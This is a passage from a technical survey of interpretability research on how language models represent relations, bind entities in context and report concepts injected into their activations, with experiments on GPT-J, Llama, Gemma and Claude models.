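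Other errors come from the order of events or words. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 models on statements about which of two events came first. The models then inferred more often than chance that the earlier event had caused the later one, and larger models made this error more often. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) found that some models did worse when a text named the effect before the cause, particularly without explicit causal words.

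In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024), models did well on stories told from cause to effect and worse on stories told backwards. The order no longer mattered when a model first extracted a causal graph from the story and the researchers used that graph to answer the questions. The models could recover the causal direction from the text but did not always use it when they answered directly.

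The relation "is a kind of", as in "a dog is a kind of animal", also runs one way, and experiments on it show how researchers could study direction inside a model. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reversed the order of such word pairs, which lowered the probes' accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points for one direction of the relation and by 24 to 29 points for the other. The researchers also used patching to insert and remove sparse-autoencoder features, and only Llama 3.1 showed strong effects in both cases.

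A similar test for causes could use "The lever moves the gate" and "The lever is moved by the gate". Both sentences name the lever first, but the causal link runs in opposite directions. "The gate is moved by the lever" means the same as the first sentence but names the gate first. Researchers could patch an activation from one sentence into another, then ask the model whether pushing the lever moves the gate and whether pushing the gate moves the lever. Reversing the causal link should change one answer from yes to no and the other from no to yes, which a general shift towards "yes" could not do. Patching between the two sentences with the same meaning should change neither answer.

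## Relations stored in the weights

To continue "The capital of France is", a model has to retrieve a fact from its weights that it learned in training. Researchers split such a fact into a subject (France), a relation (having a capital) and an object (Paris). The model may have a representation of the relation that it can apply to any country, or it may only have learned to associate particular countries with particular cities.

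### From subject to object in one step

Many layers of computation lie between the activation at "France" and the model's answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for some relations a very simple formula comes close to all of it. Let s be the activation at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and o the final activation, from which the model predicts the object. Then, for most subjects of the relation:

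o ≈ Ws + b

The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject. To find them, the researchers take eight facts with the same relation and compute the Jacobian J of o with respect to s for each, much as in the Jacobian lens. If F is the model's own computation and s₁ is one of the eight subjects, then for subjects close to s₁:

F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J₁(s − s₁) = J₁s + (F(s₁) − J₁s₁)

W is the average of the eight Jacobians, and b is the average of the eight terms in brackets. This W makes o change too little, so the researchers multiply it by a constant greater than one.

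The test covered 47 relations, such as the instrument a musician plays or the colour of a fruit, and used facts that the model already got right. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the formula gave the same first token as the model for most subjects in 48 per cent of the relations. It worked much less well on the subject's vector from before the first layer, so the early layers must add information about the subject that the formula needs.

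To test whether the model uses this information, Hernandez and colleagues ran the formula backwards. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". They took the final activation o′ for Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar, and changed the activation at "Miles Davis" to:

s′ = s + W⁻¹(o′ − o)

The model then answered "guitar". For the relations Hernandez and colleagues examined most closely, such edits worked about as well as replacing the whole activation with the other musician's. They also found the true answer in activations when the model gave a false one. If a prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, the model almost always repeated "Oslo". On prompts like this, the formula ranked the true answer first 54 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the model.

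The formula failed for many relations that the model completed correctly. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6 per cent of the time. The formula did worst on relations whose objects are names of people or companies.

### What the formula captures

Part of the variation comes from the training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often subjects and objects occurred together in the training text of the OLMo models. The count correlated strongly with how well the edits worked (r = 0.82). In the 7-billion-parameter model, edits worked almost perfectly once a relation's subject-object pairs had occurred together about a thousand times on average, even early in training. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear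 Properties in Language Models*, used a trained probe instead of Jacobians and found that the fit also varied with the model, the layer and the phrasing of the relation.

Even where the formula works, W may not represent the relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to each relation and applied it to the subjects of all the others. The formulas for the gender typically associated with an occupation, with a university degree and with a character trait were nearly interchangeable. The one fitted to occupations did better on character traits than the one fitted to them. They conclude that these formulas extract a broad property, such as gender or country, whatever the subject is. A formula that extracts "country" would work for both capital cities and national dishes, even though the two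 are related to a country in different ways.

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) predict, without using the relation, where the formula will work. They compute Jacobians on neutral prompts such as "France is known for" and measure how highly the result ranks the model's answer to the real question. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the formula's success. The formula for capitals may therefore work largely because "Paris" is already prominent in the activation for France.

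Rohweder and colleagues also tested the parts of the formulas on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The formula for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of them. It still gave 12 when its W was replaced with the W from the formula for largest cities, but b alone gave none. When the formula for largest cities used the W for capitals, its correct answers fell from 12 to 8. So W mostly supplies information about the country, and b selects which kind of information to output. The samples are small, but the results suggest a route that needs little knowledge of the relation, like the shortcut that Nanda suspected in Qwen's two-hop answers.

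### Vectors for an operation

A representation is a better candidate for the relation itself if researchers can separate it from any subject. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for one in prompts that teach a task by example, such as "hot → cold, big → small" followed by a new word. They shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed a pattern, then patched in each attention head's average output from intact prompts. In GPT-J, they picked the ten heads that did the most to restore the right answers across many tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task.

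Todd and colleagues then gave the model a single word without examples and added a function vector to the activation at the last token. Over six tasks, including opposites, capitals and translation into French, accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in the largest Llama 2. These figures cover only words that the models got right when given examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', adding the vector raised the share of answers containing the opposite of x from 0.3 to 67.7 per cent.

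The vector triggers an operation that later layers carry out, which explains why adding it in late layers has little effect. Adding the vector v can't by itself turn a word into its opposite. If it changed "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", adding it twice would change nothing, so v would have to be zero.

Some operations can also be combined. To get the capital of the last country in a list, Todd and colleagues computed:

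capital of the last = capital of the first + copy the last − copy the first

This vector gave the right capital 60 per cent of the time, while GPT-J, given ten examples of the combined task, was right only 32 per cent of the time. But the same arithmetic worked less than 10 per cent of the time for opposites and French translations.

The vector for capitals may work partly by making one type of answer more likely. When the researchers applied the unembedding to it, the top words were Moscow, Bangkok and Paris. A substitute that matched only its top 100 words still gave the correct capital 58 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the original. A similar substitute for the opposites vector was correct 5 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the original, so the vector for opposites must contain more than a list of likely answers.

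Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether the function vector for a relation stays the same when the question format changes. They studied seven relations, including opposites and cause and effect (as in rain and wet), in four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. For the same relation, vectors from open questions and from multiple-choice questions were almost at right angles. The researchers then searched for attention heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation across formats. In all four models, the top five heads from this search included none of the top five for function vectors.

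Function vectors from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" when added to a prompt ending in "salty", but those from French examples favoured French words, and those from multiple-choice questions favoured an opening bracket. Vectors from the other heads favoured "sweet" in all three cases, but their effects were usually smaller, and they did almost nothing in prompts without examples. The heads that most affect the answer thus hold a version of the relation tied to the format, while the more general version has less influence.

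### Two relations in a row

Some questions, such as "What is the Spanish word for the opposite of 'hot'?", require a model to apply one relation after another. In Claude models, the attribution graph for Dallas and the exchanges with the Jacobian lens gave evidence of an intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) show in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* that a model doesn't always take such a step. They tested 18 kinds of two-step task, mainly on the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Even on examples where the model could do each step separately, it failed the combined task 20 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the task.

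They used the logit lens to look for the intermediate answer in examples the model got right. When the model translated opposites into Spanish, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared. About 82 per cent of examples showed either a clear intermediate answer or almost none, and whether one appeared was only weakly related to accuracy. The model tended to go directly to the result on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding brings it close to the answer's unembedding vector (r² = 0.65).

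The logit lens can miss a concept stored along another direction, so Khandelwal and Pavlick also patched activations between tasks. For example, one prompt might ask for the opposite of "hot" in Spanish and another for the opposite of "big" in German. They took an activation from the German prompt where the intermediate answer was clearest and copied it into the Spanish prompt. If the copied activation contains "small", later layers should translate that into Spanish as "pequeño", which answers neither prompt.

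On average, the score of this mixed answer rose by 0.20, which is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate word. The score of the German answer rose by 0.24, so the activation also contained that answer or an instruction to translate into German. Effects were smaller for questions about the companies behind products, but larger when the lens had shown an intermediate answer than when it hadn't. In arithmetic, patching mostly transferred the other prompt's final answer, which is not evidence of an intermediate step.

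### One feature per relation

Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder to have a feature for each relation. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) do this for GPT-2, which they first fine-tuned on facts about 1,000 fictional people. They start with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, then reserve one feature, or slot, for each of six relations, such as birth date and university. They train it further to activate the right slot for each question, keep the slots uncorrelated with its other 10,000 features, and make the answer predictable from the slots.

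Swapping one slot for another changed the relation as intended in 94.8 per cent of cases, and the slots also responded correctly to new phrasings of the questions. The model therefore uses information that the slots can control. But the training assumes that the researchers have a complete list of relations, that each question involves exactly one of them, and that one feature is enough for each. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the match between slots and relations comes from the supervision and need not reflect how GPT-2 organises them. A slot for "university" represents only which fact the question asks for, not the link between a particular person and a particular university.

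### Running a relation backwards

If a model represents how France and Paris are related, learning that the capital of France is Paris should also let it name the country whose capital is Paris. But language models trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is" with A, a failure known as the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that a fair test needs the correct inverse relation. "Paris is the capital of France" implies that France has Paris as its capital, not that France is the capital of Paris.

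A small calculation shows how a network can store a fact in one direction only. Let f and p be perpendicular vectors of length one for France and Paris, and let the weights be the matrix M = p fᵀ. Then:

M f = p (f·f) = p

M p = p (f·p) = 0

The matrix maps France to Paris, but it maps Paris to zero. Mapping Paris back to France requires another matrix, f pᵀ. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model. Under its assumptions, training only on forward facts leaves the weights for the reverse direction at zero.

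Some training methods reduce the problem. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined whether they give a model one representation for both directions of a fact. The facts were invented, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey through Time". The training data included many facts in both directions, but the test facts only forwards. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy on the reversed test facts was close to zero. When the training hid parts of each fact and the model had to fill them in, Gemma 3 4B reached 45 per cent and BERT 86 per cent. Both fell to zero if the training never hid the name that answers the reverse question. The models had to be trained to predict Daphne Barrington from the title, so they had not derived the reverse fact from the forward one.

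Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations from which the models answered the forward and reverse questions, and found that they stayed far apart. In Gemma, a linear probe could not tell whether a step between activations led from a fact to its own reverse or to an unrelated fact. The researchers take this as a sign that the model stores the two directions as separate entries. The evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because a nonlinear link could exist, and activations that lead to different answers may differ even if earlier layers used a shared representation.

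A large model can usually match countries and capitals in both directions, but this doesn't show that it has a single representation of the relation, because its training text contained both directions. The edits by Hernandez and colleagues can't settle the question either, since they change the activation at the subject's name, which the reverse question doesn't contain. Researchers would have to change the weights so that the model names Lyon as the capital of France, then ask it which country has Lyon as its capital. If it answered "France" without any training on the reverse question, the two directions would share something. So far, the linear formulas look more like ways to reach an answer than representations of a relation. Function vectors come closer to representing a relation because they can apply an operation to new words, but they depend on the format of the examples.

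## Relations stated in the prompt

A prompt can state a relation that no training text contains, such as "Ana has the key, Ben has the map". To answer "Who has the key?", the model has to record the pairs in its activations as it processes the sentence, because the fact isn't stored in its weights. As with the coloured shapes, a list of active features would not show which person has which object.

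### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives both members of a pair the same abstract label, called a binding identifier. Ana and the key would share one identifier, and Ben and the map would share another. To answer "What does Ana have?", the model would find the object whose identifier matches Ana's.

They also proposed that the model simply adds the identifier to the activation as a vector:

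activation at "key" = f(key) + b₁

activation at "map" = f(map) + b₂

Here f(key) represents the key no matter who has it, and b₁ is the same for any object in the first pair. The names have their own identifier vectors. To find the difference Δ = b₂ − b₁, the researchers average the activations of many objects in second pairs and subtract the average for many objects in first pairs, so that the particular objects cancel out.

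The researchers can then swap the identifiers by adding Δ to the activation at "key" and subtracting it from the activation at "map". The key now has Ben's identifier and the map has Ana's, so the model should answer that Ana has the map, even though the prompt is unchanged.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, with prompts that named two people and the countries they lived in. The table gives the percentage of correct answers according to the original prompt:

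| Identifiers exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| On the countries | 0 | 3 |
| On the people | 0 | 1 |
| On both | 97 | 99 |
| None, but random vectors of the same length added | 97 to 98 | 100 |

Swapping the identifiers on one side made the model attribute almost every country to the wrong person. Swapping them on both sides restored the right answers, because each person's identifier matched their country's again. If the edits had merely damaged the activations, making both should have made the answers worse. The experiment shows that the model uses the identifiers to link particular people to particular countries.

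The identifiers also transfer between tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt removed the model's identifiers, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33 per cent). Adding identifiers from a task about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 71 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the original task's identifiers. Adding those from a task with longer descriptions of people's jobs raised it to only 47 per cent.

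All sufficiently large models in the LLaMA and Pythia families had such identifiers, and the exchanges worked better in larger models. But in one question-answering task, the model bound the two items with a different mechanism that links them directly.

### Retrieval by position, word and pointer

Identifiers that were close together in activation space were hard for the model to tell apart. This could cause trouble in long lists, and Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models don't rely on one kind of label there. They distinguish three ways to retrieve an object:

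- by position, such as "the object in the second pair"
- by word, such as "the object that goes with Ana"
- by a direct pointer to the object's token

To separate these, they patch the activation at the end of one prompt into another prompt. Suppose the original prompt pairs Ana with the key, Ben with the map, Cal with the pen and Dan with the cup, and asks what Dan has. The other prompt lists Ben with the key, Ana with the pen, Cal with the map and Dan with the cup, and asks what Ana has. The answer to the original question then depends on what the copied activation contains:

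| Content of the copied activation | Answer after patching |
|---|---|
| The position "second pair" | map |
| The word "Ana" | key |
| A pointer to "pen" | pen |
| Nothing relevant | cup |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In detailed tests on Gemma 2 2B, using lists of 20 groups of three items, position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers. Many of the other answers there came from groups near the indicated position, so the model represented that position only roughly.

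In the middle of the list, the model relied more on the word or the pointer, depending on the answer's place in its group. It mostly used the word when the answer came last, as in "What does Ana have?". When the answer comes first, as in "Who has the key?", the model can't find "Ana" by matching the word "key", because "Ana" comes before "key" and so its activation contains nothing about the key. An earlier step has to find the pair and pass on a pointer to "Ana". When the answer was the middle item of three, the model used both methods.

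To test whether the "pointer" is simply the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer did not occur in the original prompt. The model did not output that answer when they copied the activation at the usual layer, but did when they copied it one layer later. The earlier activation must therefore have contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original prompt.

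They combined the three mechanisms into a formula for the score of the item in group i:

score(i) = w₁ × bell curve around position p + w₂ (if i is the group found by word) + w₃ (if i is the group found by pointer)

The bell curve is wide in the middle of the list and narrow at the ends. This formula's probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's, where 1 means identical. A formula using only the exact position scored 0.44, slightly below the score for treating all groups as equally likely. These comparisons use averages over 150 patches for each combination of positions, so the formula predicts the model's typical behaviour better than it predicts any single answer.

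### Lookbacks and characters' beliefs

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes how attention could carry out such a retrieval through a mechanism called a lookback. The model copies one piece of information, such as "first person", to two later tokens. The copy at "key" serves as an address for other information stored there, the payload. The copy at the end of the question "What does Ana have?" serves as a pointer. An attention head's query contains the pointer, and its key vector at the word "key" contains the address. Because the two match, the head moves the payload to the end of the prompt.

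In their account, the model performs two lookbacks. The first finds the label "first object", and the second uses this label to find the word "key".

Prakash and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 70B with 80 pairs of stories about characters who fill containers with drinks. They used causal abstraction, comparing the model's answers after each patch with those of an algorithm that performs the two lookbacks. With Ana and Ben as the characters, the main experiment works like this:

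- In the original story, Ana fills a bottle with beer and then Ben fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Ben believes the cup contains, and the answer is "coffee".
- In the other story, Ben comes first and fills the cup with tea. The answer to the same question is "tea".

The researchers copied the activation at the end of the second prompt into the first. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the activation already contained the answer. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both prompts but is what the algorithm predicts if the activation contains the label "first drink". The result was the same whether they replaced the whole activation or only a learned part of it, so a dormant pathway found by the search can't explain it.

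Other patches located the earlier steps. Between layers 33 and 38, exchanging the addresses and payloads stored at the two drinks made the model name the other drink. Exchanging the labels at the names and containers worked between layers 20 and 34, but only if the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the address and the pointer both changed and still matched, so the exchange had no net effect, as when both sets of binding identifiers were exchanged.

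In these stories, neither character sees what the other does, so the answer is either the drink the character poured or "unknown". A model can answer correctly by recording who filled what. Beliefs matter more when the story adds that Ana can see Ben's actions. Prakash and colleagues found evidence of another lookback that connects this added sentence to the question. Between layers 24 and 31, changing only the sentence's activations, or only those of the question and answer, had no effect, but changing both did. Because the stories had only two characters, they could not determine exactly what information this lookback retrieves.

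### When the pairs change

Suppose the prompt continues, "Ana and Ben swap objects." The model could update the pairs immediately, so that the activations link Ana to the map. Or it could keep the original pairs and apply the swap only when answering a question.

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) found evidence for the second option. The prompts put three objects in three boxes and then swapped the contents of two boxes. Patching the activation at the end of the question changed the answers more strongly and consistently than patching at the end of the swap instruction. Information about the object also went directly from its original mention to the end of the prompt, without passing through an updated representation of the box.

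In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89 per cent of the questions, compared with 100 per cent for the full model and 34 per cent for random sets of 38 heads. Changing the identifier in either the query or the key vectors of the relevant heads redirected their attention, but the two changes mostly cancelled out when made together. In Llama models, the key vectors mattered more and the two changes did not cancel out.

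*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for prompts with several changes. Models combined the relevant information at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than updating the state step by step. They marked a removed object with a tag that suppressed it globally. This mechanism predicts several kinds of error, which the researchers confirmed.

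These results affect where researchers should look for a relation. A probe trained on the activations just after the swap might detect only the old pairs, even if the model answers every question about the new pairs correctly.

### A grid of people and relations

So far, each person has had only one object. With several relations, the model also has to record which relation links the two. Take the text "Ana has the key and wants the lamp. Ben has the map and wants the rope." Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that the model gives each object two indices, one for the person and one for the relation:

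| | Relation 1 (has) | Relation 2 (wants) |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 (Ana) | key | lamp |
| Person 2 (Ben) | map | rope |

The study tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B on longer generated texts that gave several relations for each of several people or objects. A form of linear regression predicted both indices almost perfectly from middle-layer activations, using only two to five directions. Plotted along the two most useful directions, the activations formed a grid with one cell for each combination of indices.

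To test whether the models use this grid, the researchers asked them analogy questions, such as "As Ana is to the lamp, Ben is to what?" The model has to get relation 2 from the lamp and person 2 from Ben, then find the rope. The researchers also moved an object's activation across the grid and measured the model's score for that object as the answer. The score was highest when the activation was in the object's own cell and fell gradually with distance. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions reduced accuracy considerably, while doing so along random directions had little or no effect.

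Researchers could also change only one of the two indices. If the question is "As Ana is to the key, Ben is to what?", changing the key's relation index from 1 to 2 should favour "rope" over "map". In experiments of this kind, the original answer's score fell and the predicted answer's score rose. This is good evidence of structure, because the edit changes which relation the model retrieves without changing the person.

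The second index seems to combine the order in which relations appear with their meaning. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the relations of later people in a text, a regression trained on the original texts still explained about 80 per cent of the variation in the indices. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", also lay close together in the grid.

The grid was less general across subjects. Directions learned from texts about one subject, such as cities, often predicted the indices poorly in texts about another. The predictions improved when the researchers shifted the activations by the average difference between the two subjects. This improvement alone is weak evidence that the subjects share a grid, because the researchers' formula calculates a separate shift for each combination of indices. The shift itself can therefore supply the information the regression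 is supposed to find.

### Tensor products

In all of these accounts, the pairs are spread over several tokens. The activation at "key" has one identifier and the activation at "map" has another. If a model had to store the whole sentence in one activation, adding identifiers would not be enough:

f(key) + b₁ + f(map) + b₂ = f(map) + b₁ + f(key) + b₂

The left side describes "Ana has the key, Ben has the map", and the right side describes the reverse, but the sums are identical.

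Tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, solve this by multiplying. Each thing is a filler with a vector f, and each place it can occupy is a role with a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is fᵢ × rⱼ. A sentence is the sum of these matrices over all its pairs:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

As an example, let the objects be the fillers, with key = (1, 2) and map = (3, 1). The roles are "what Ana has" = (1, 0) and "what Ben has" = (0, 1). The two methods give:

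| | Ana has the key, Ben has the map | Ana has the map, Ben has the key |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all four vectors | (5, 4) | (5, 4) |
| Sum of tensor products, row 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Sum of tensor products, row 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

The plain sums are the same, but the matrices differ. To find out what Ana has, we multiply the matrix by a vector u whose product with Ana's role is 1 and whose product with every other role is 0:

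T u = f₁ (r₁·u) + f₂ (r₂·u) = f₁

Here u is (1, 0), which picks out the first column. In the first matrix this column is (1, 2), the key, and in the second it is (3, 1), the map. Such a vector exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks represent structure this way without being designed to. They fitted the vectors for fillers and roles, a linear map W and an offset b so that W T + b was as close as possible to the network's activation. Then they replaced the activation with this approximation and checked whether the network's output stayed the same.

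They first applied the method to small networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role was its distance from both ends of the list, the networks still gave the right output at least 99.98 per cent of the time. When all letters had the same role, which amounts to a plain sum, the outputs were mostly wrong. A scheme that defined roles by the neighbouring letters worked less well than the distance scheme, even though it allowed 729 roles instead of 21, so having more numbers to fit doesn't alone explain the result.

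McCoy and colleagues also found this structure in seven large language models, mostly by studying the activation at the full stop that ends a sentence. They could edit specific parts of it. For example, when they changed the role of "clever" in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" from describing the subject to describing the object, the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The fitted vectors also worked for new combinations, such as "scientist" as a subject when it had never been a subject in the fitting data. A separate feature for every word in every role would not explain this.

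The method is limited as a test of structure because the researchers choose the roles in advance, and a rich set of roles can imitate a simpler one. If a network recorded only each letter's distance from the start of the list, roles that also included the distance from the end would fit it just as well. A good fit therefore shows that the roles are sufficient, but not that the network distinguishes all of them. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the network itself computes tensor products.

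### Patches built from fillers and roles

If activations have this structure, researchers should be able to calculate a patch instead of copying it from another run. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, did this with prompts like "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which a model should complete with "actor". To make it answer "linguist", an ordinary patch copies an activation from a prompt about a linguist. Zhang and McCoy instead changed the original activation h:

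h′ = h + W((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject)

They compared the two kinds of patch at every layer and token position in OLMo 2 13B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. The effects were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.9998 and an average difference of about 0.001 on a scale where 1 means a patch fully changes the answer.

This agreement is impressive, but it doesn't require the tensor product. Only the subject changes in this test, so the formula replaces "actor" with "linguist" by adding one fixed vector. The same patch would work in a model with separate features for "actor as subject" and "linguist as subject". The patch also keeps the rest of the original activation, including anything the formula misses, and in some language models the formula explained only somewhat more than 60 per cent of the variance in activations at the full stop. McCoy and colleagues' tests with "clever"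 and with new subjects are better evidence about binding, since they use the same filler in different roles.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) applies the idea to a model that plays Othello. The squares are the roles, and each can be empty or hold the player's or the opponent's piece. Separate linear probes would need 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares. The tensor product probe instead combines 64 vectors for the squares with three for their contents.

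### Longer and more natural texts

Most of these experiments use short, regular sentences and a few pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs open models could handle. They increased the number of pairs until a model's accuracy fell below the midpoint between its accuracy on a single pair and chance. For 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, this took between 3 and 24 pairs. The three models at 24 may handle more, since the test stopped there.

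Size alone did not determine the result. Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 rose from 3 pairs at 0.5 billion to at least 24 at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7 billion. These models are much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so the numbers are not limits for current chatbots. The results do show that a mechanism found with two or three pairs may already fail at ten.

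Long texts also change the balance between mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups in their lists, and their account still fitted well when the text was ten times as long. With 10,000 tokens of filler, retrieval by word became weaker, and information about position almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The filler contained no other people or objects to keep track of, so the task was easier than it would be in a real document of that length.

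There is little evidence from natural text. Dai and colleagues looked for their grid in a standard collection of real documents and found signs of it only where the text resembled their training examples. Their generated texts also leave out a common case, in which a thing changes its place in the relation. In "Ana has the key. The key opens the chest", the key is first the thing someone has and then the thing that opens something else. Dai and colleagues did not study how a model assigns indices in such cases.

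Even within simple sentences, a representation may not generalise. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, trained probes to detect who did what to whom in sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. At the end of the sentence, the probes were about 98 per cent accurate on the full activations but only 57 to 59 per cent accurate on the part that the Jacobian lens displays, which fits the earlier finding that the lens's word lists don't show roles. On a pair of people absent from training, accuracy on the full activations fell to 28 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the design of the test, which used only three pairs, so a probe could easily learn directions specific to the pairs it was trained on. McCoy and colleagues used 80 occupations in their simple sentences, which may be why their vectors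 worked in new combinations.

Nested relations, as in "Ana thinks that Ben has the map", are harder still. McCoy and colleagues included sentences with two clauses, such as one about a runner who avoided a magician after a sailor hired a photographer, but the clauses are side by side and neither is the object of a belief. A tensor product can represent nesting by using a whole clause as a filler, but the matrix grows quickly. Zhang and McCoy's patches used 128 numbers for each filler and 4 for each role, or 512 for a clause. Nesting that clause in another takes 4 × 512 = 2,048 numbers, and one more level takes 8,192, which is twice the length of an activation in the smallest Llama 2. A model that handles deeper nesting would have to compress these products or spread them over several tokens, and none of these experiments tested which it does.

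## Reports of inserted concepts

If a model answers that Ana has the key, researchers can check the answer against the prompt. They can't check a model's description of its own state this way, because the prompt doesn't record that state. The model may only be imitating the many such descriptions in its training text.

In concept injection, researchers add a concept to a model's activations, then ask the model whether it detects anything. Because they know which concept they added, they can check the model's answer. Lindsey introduced this test, using Anthropic's Claude models.

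### Adding a known concept

To build a vector for bread, researchers use the same "Tell me about" requests as in the J-space experiments: they take the activation just before the model responds about bread and subtract the average for other words. In a new conversation, they add this vector v to the residual stream at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, the researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so in half of the trials. They then ask, "Do you detect an injected thought?", and what the thought is about. They use the same prompt whether or not they inject anything, so the model can't learn the right answer from the prompt.

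Lindsey sets four criteria for a model's report of its present state. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state (grounding). This dependence must not run through the model's own output (internality), and the model must represent that it is in the state before it reports it (metacognitive representation). A model that wrote three sentences about bread and inferred from them that something was wrong would fail the internality criterion.

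The last criterion excludes correct answers that the model can give without representing its own state. Suppose researchers inject a vector for "love" and ask the model what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about", and the vector then makes "love" the most likely next word. A yes-or-no question is harder to answer this way, because the vector promotes the word "love" and has no obvious link to "yes".

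### Results in Claude models

Lindsey tested nine Claude models with 50 randomly chosen words. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected concept before mentioning that concept, and identified it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the most effective injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the models that Anthropic had released never claimed to detect one, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent.

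Weak injections usually had no effect on the answer, and strong ones made the model write about the concept instead of answering. Sometimes the model denied detecting an injected thought, but the concept affected the wording of its denial. After an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

A model might claim to detect a concept only because doing so lets it mention that concept. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt so that the model could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The detection rate was 18 per cent over 50 trials, so this explanation seems unlikely. Describing the experiment in the prompt mattered more. When the prompt only asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the rate of "yes" from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 answers hinted at the injected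 concept.

The model might also process the injected concept as if it were a word in its prompt. In another test, Lindsey injected a concept at the tokens of an unrelated sentence. The models could often name a word related to the concept when asked what they were thinking about, and still copy the sentence exactly when asked to repeat it. All of them succeeded at both tasks at rates well above chance, although the Opus models succeeded considerably less often when the prompt no longer told them to answer immediately.

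### How Gemma detects an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* examines the computation behind such reports in Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37. The model reported detecting a concept in about 39 per cent of the trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one. Detection rates varied widely between concepts, with 97 per cent for "trees" and zero for "monuments".

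To study naming separately from detection, the researchers started the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model complete it. The model detected injections most easily in the middle layers but named them most easily in late layers, where the vector promotes its word most directly.

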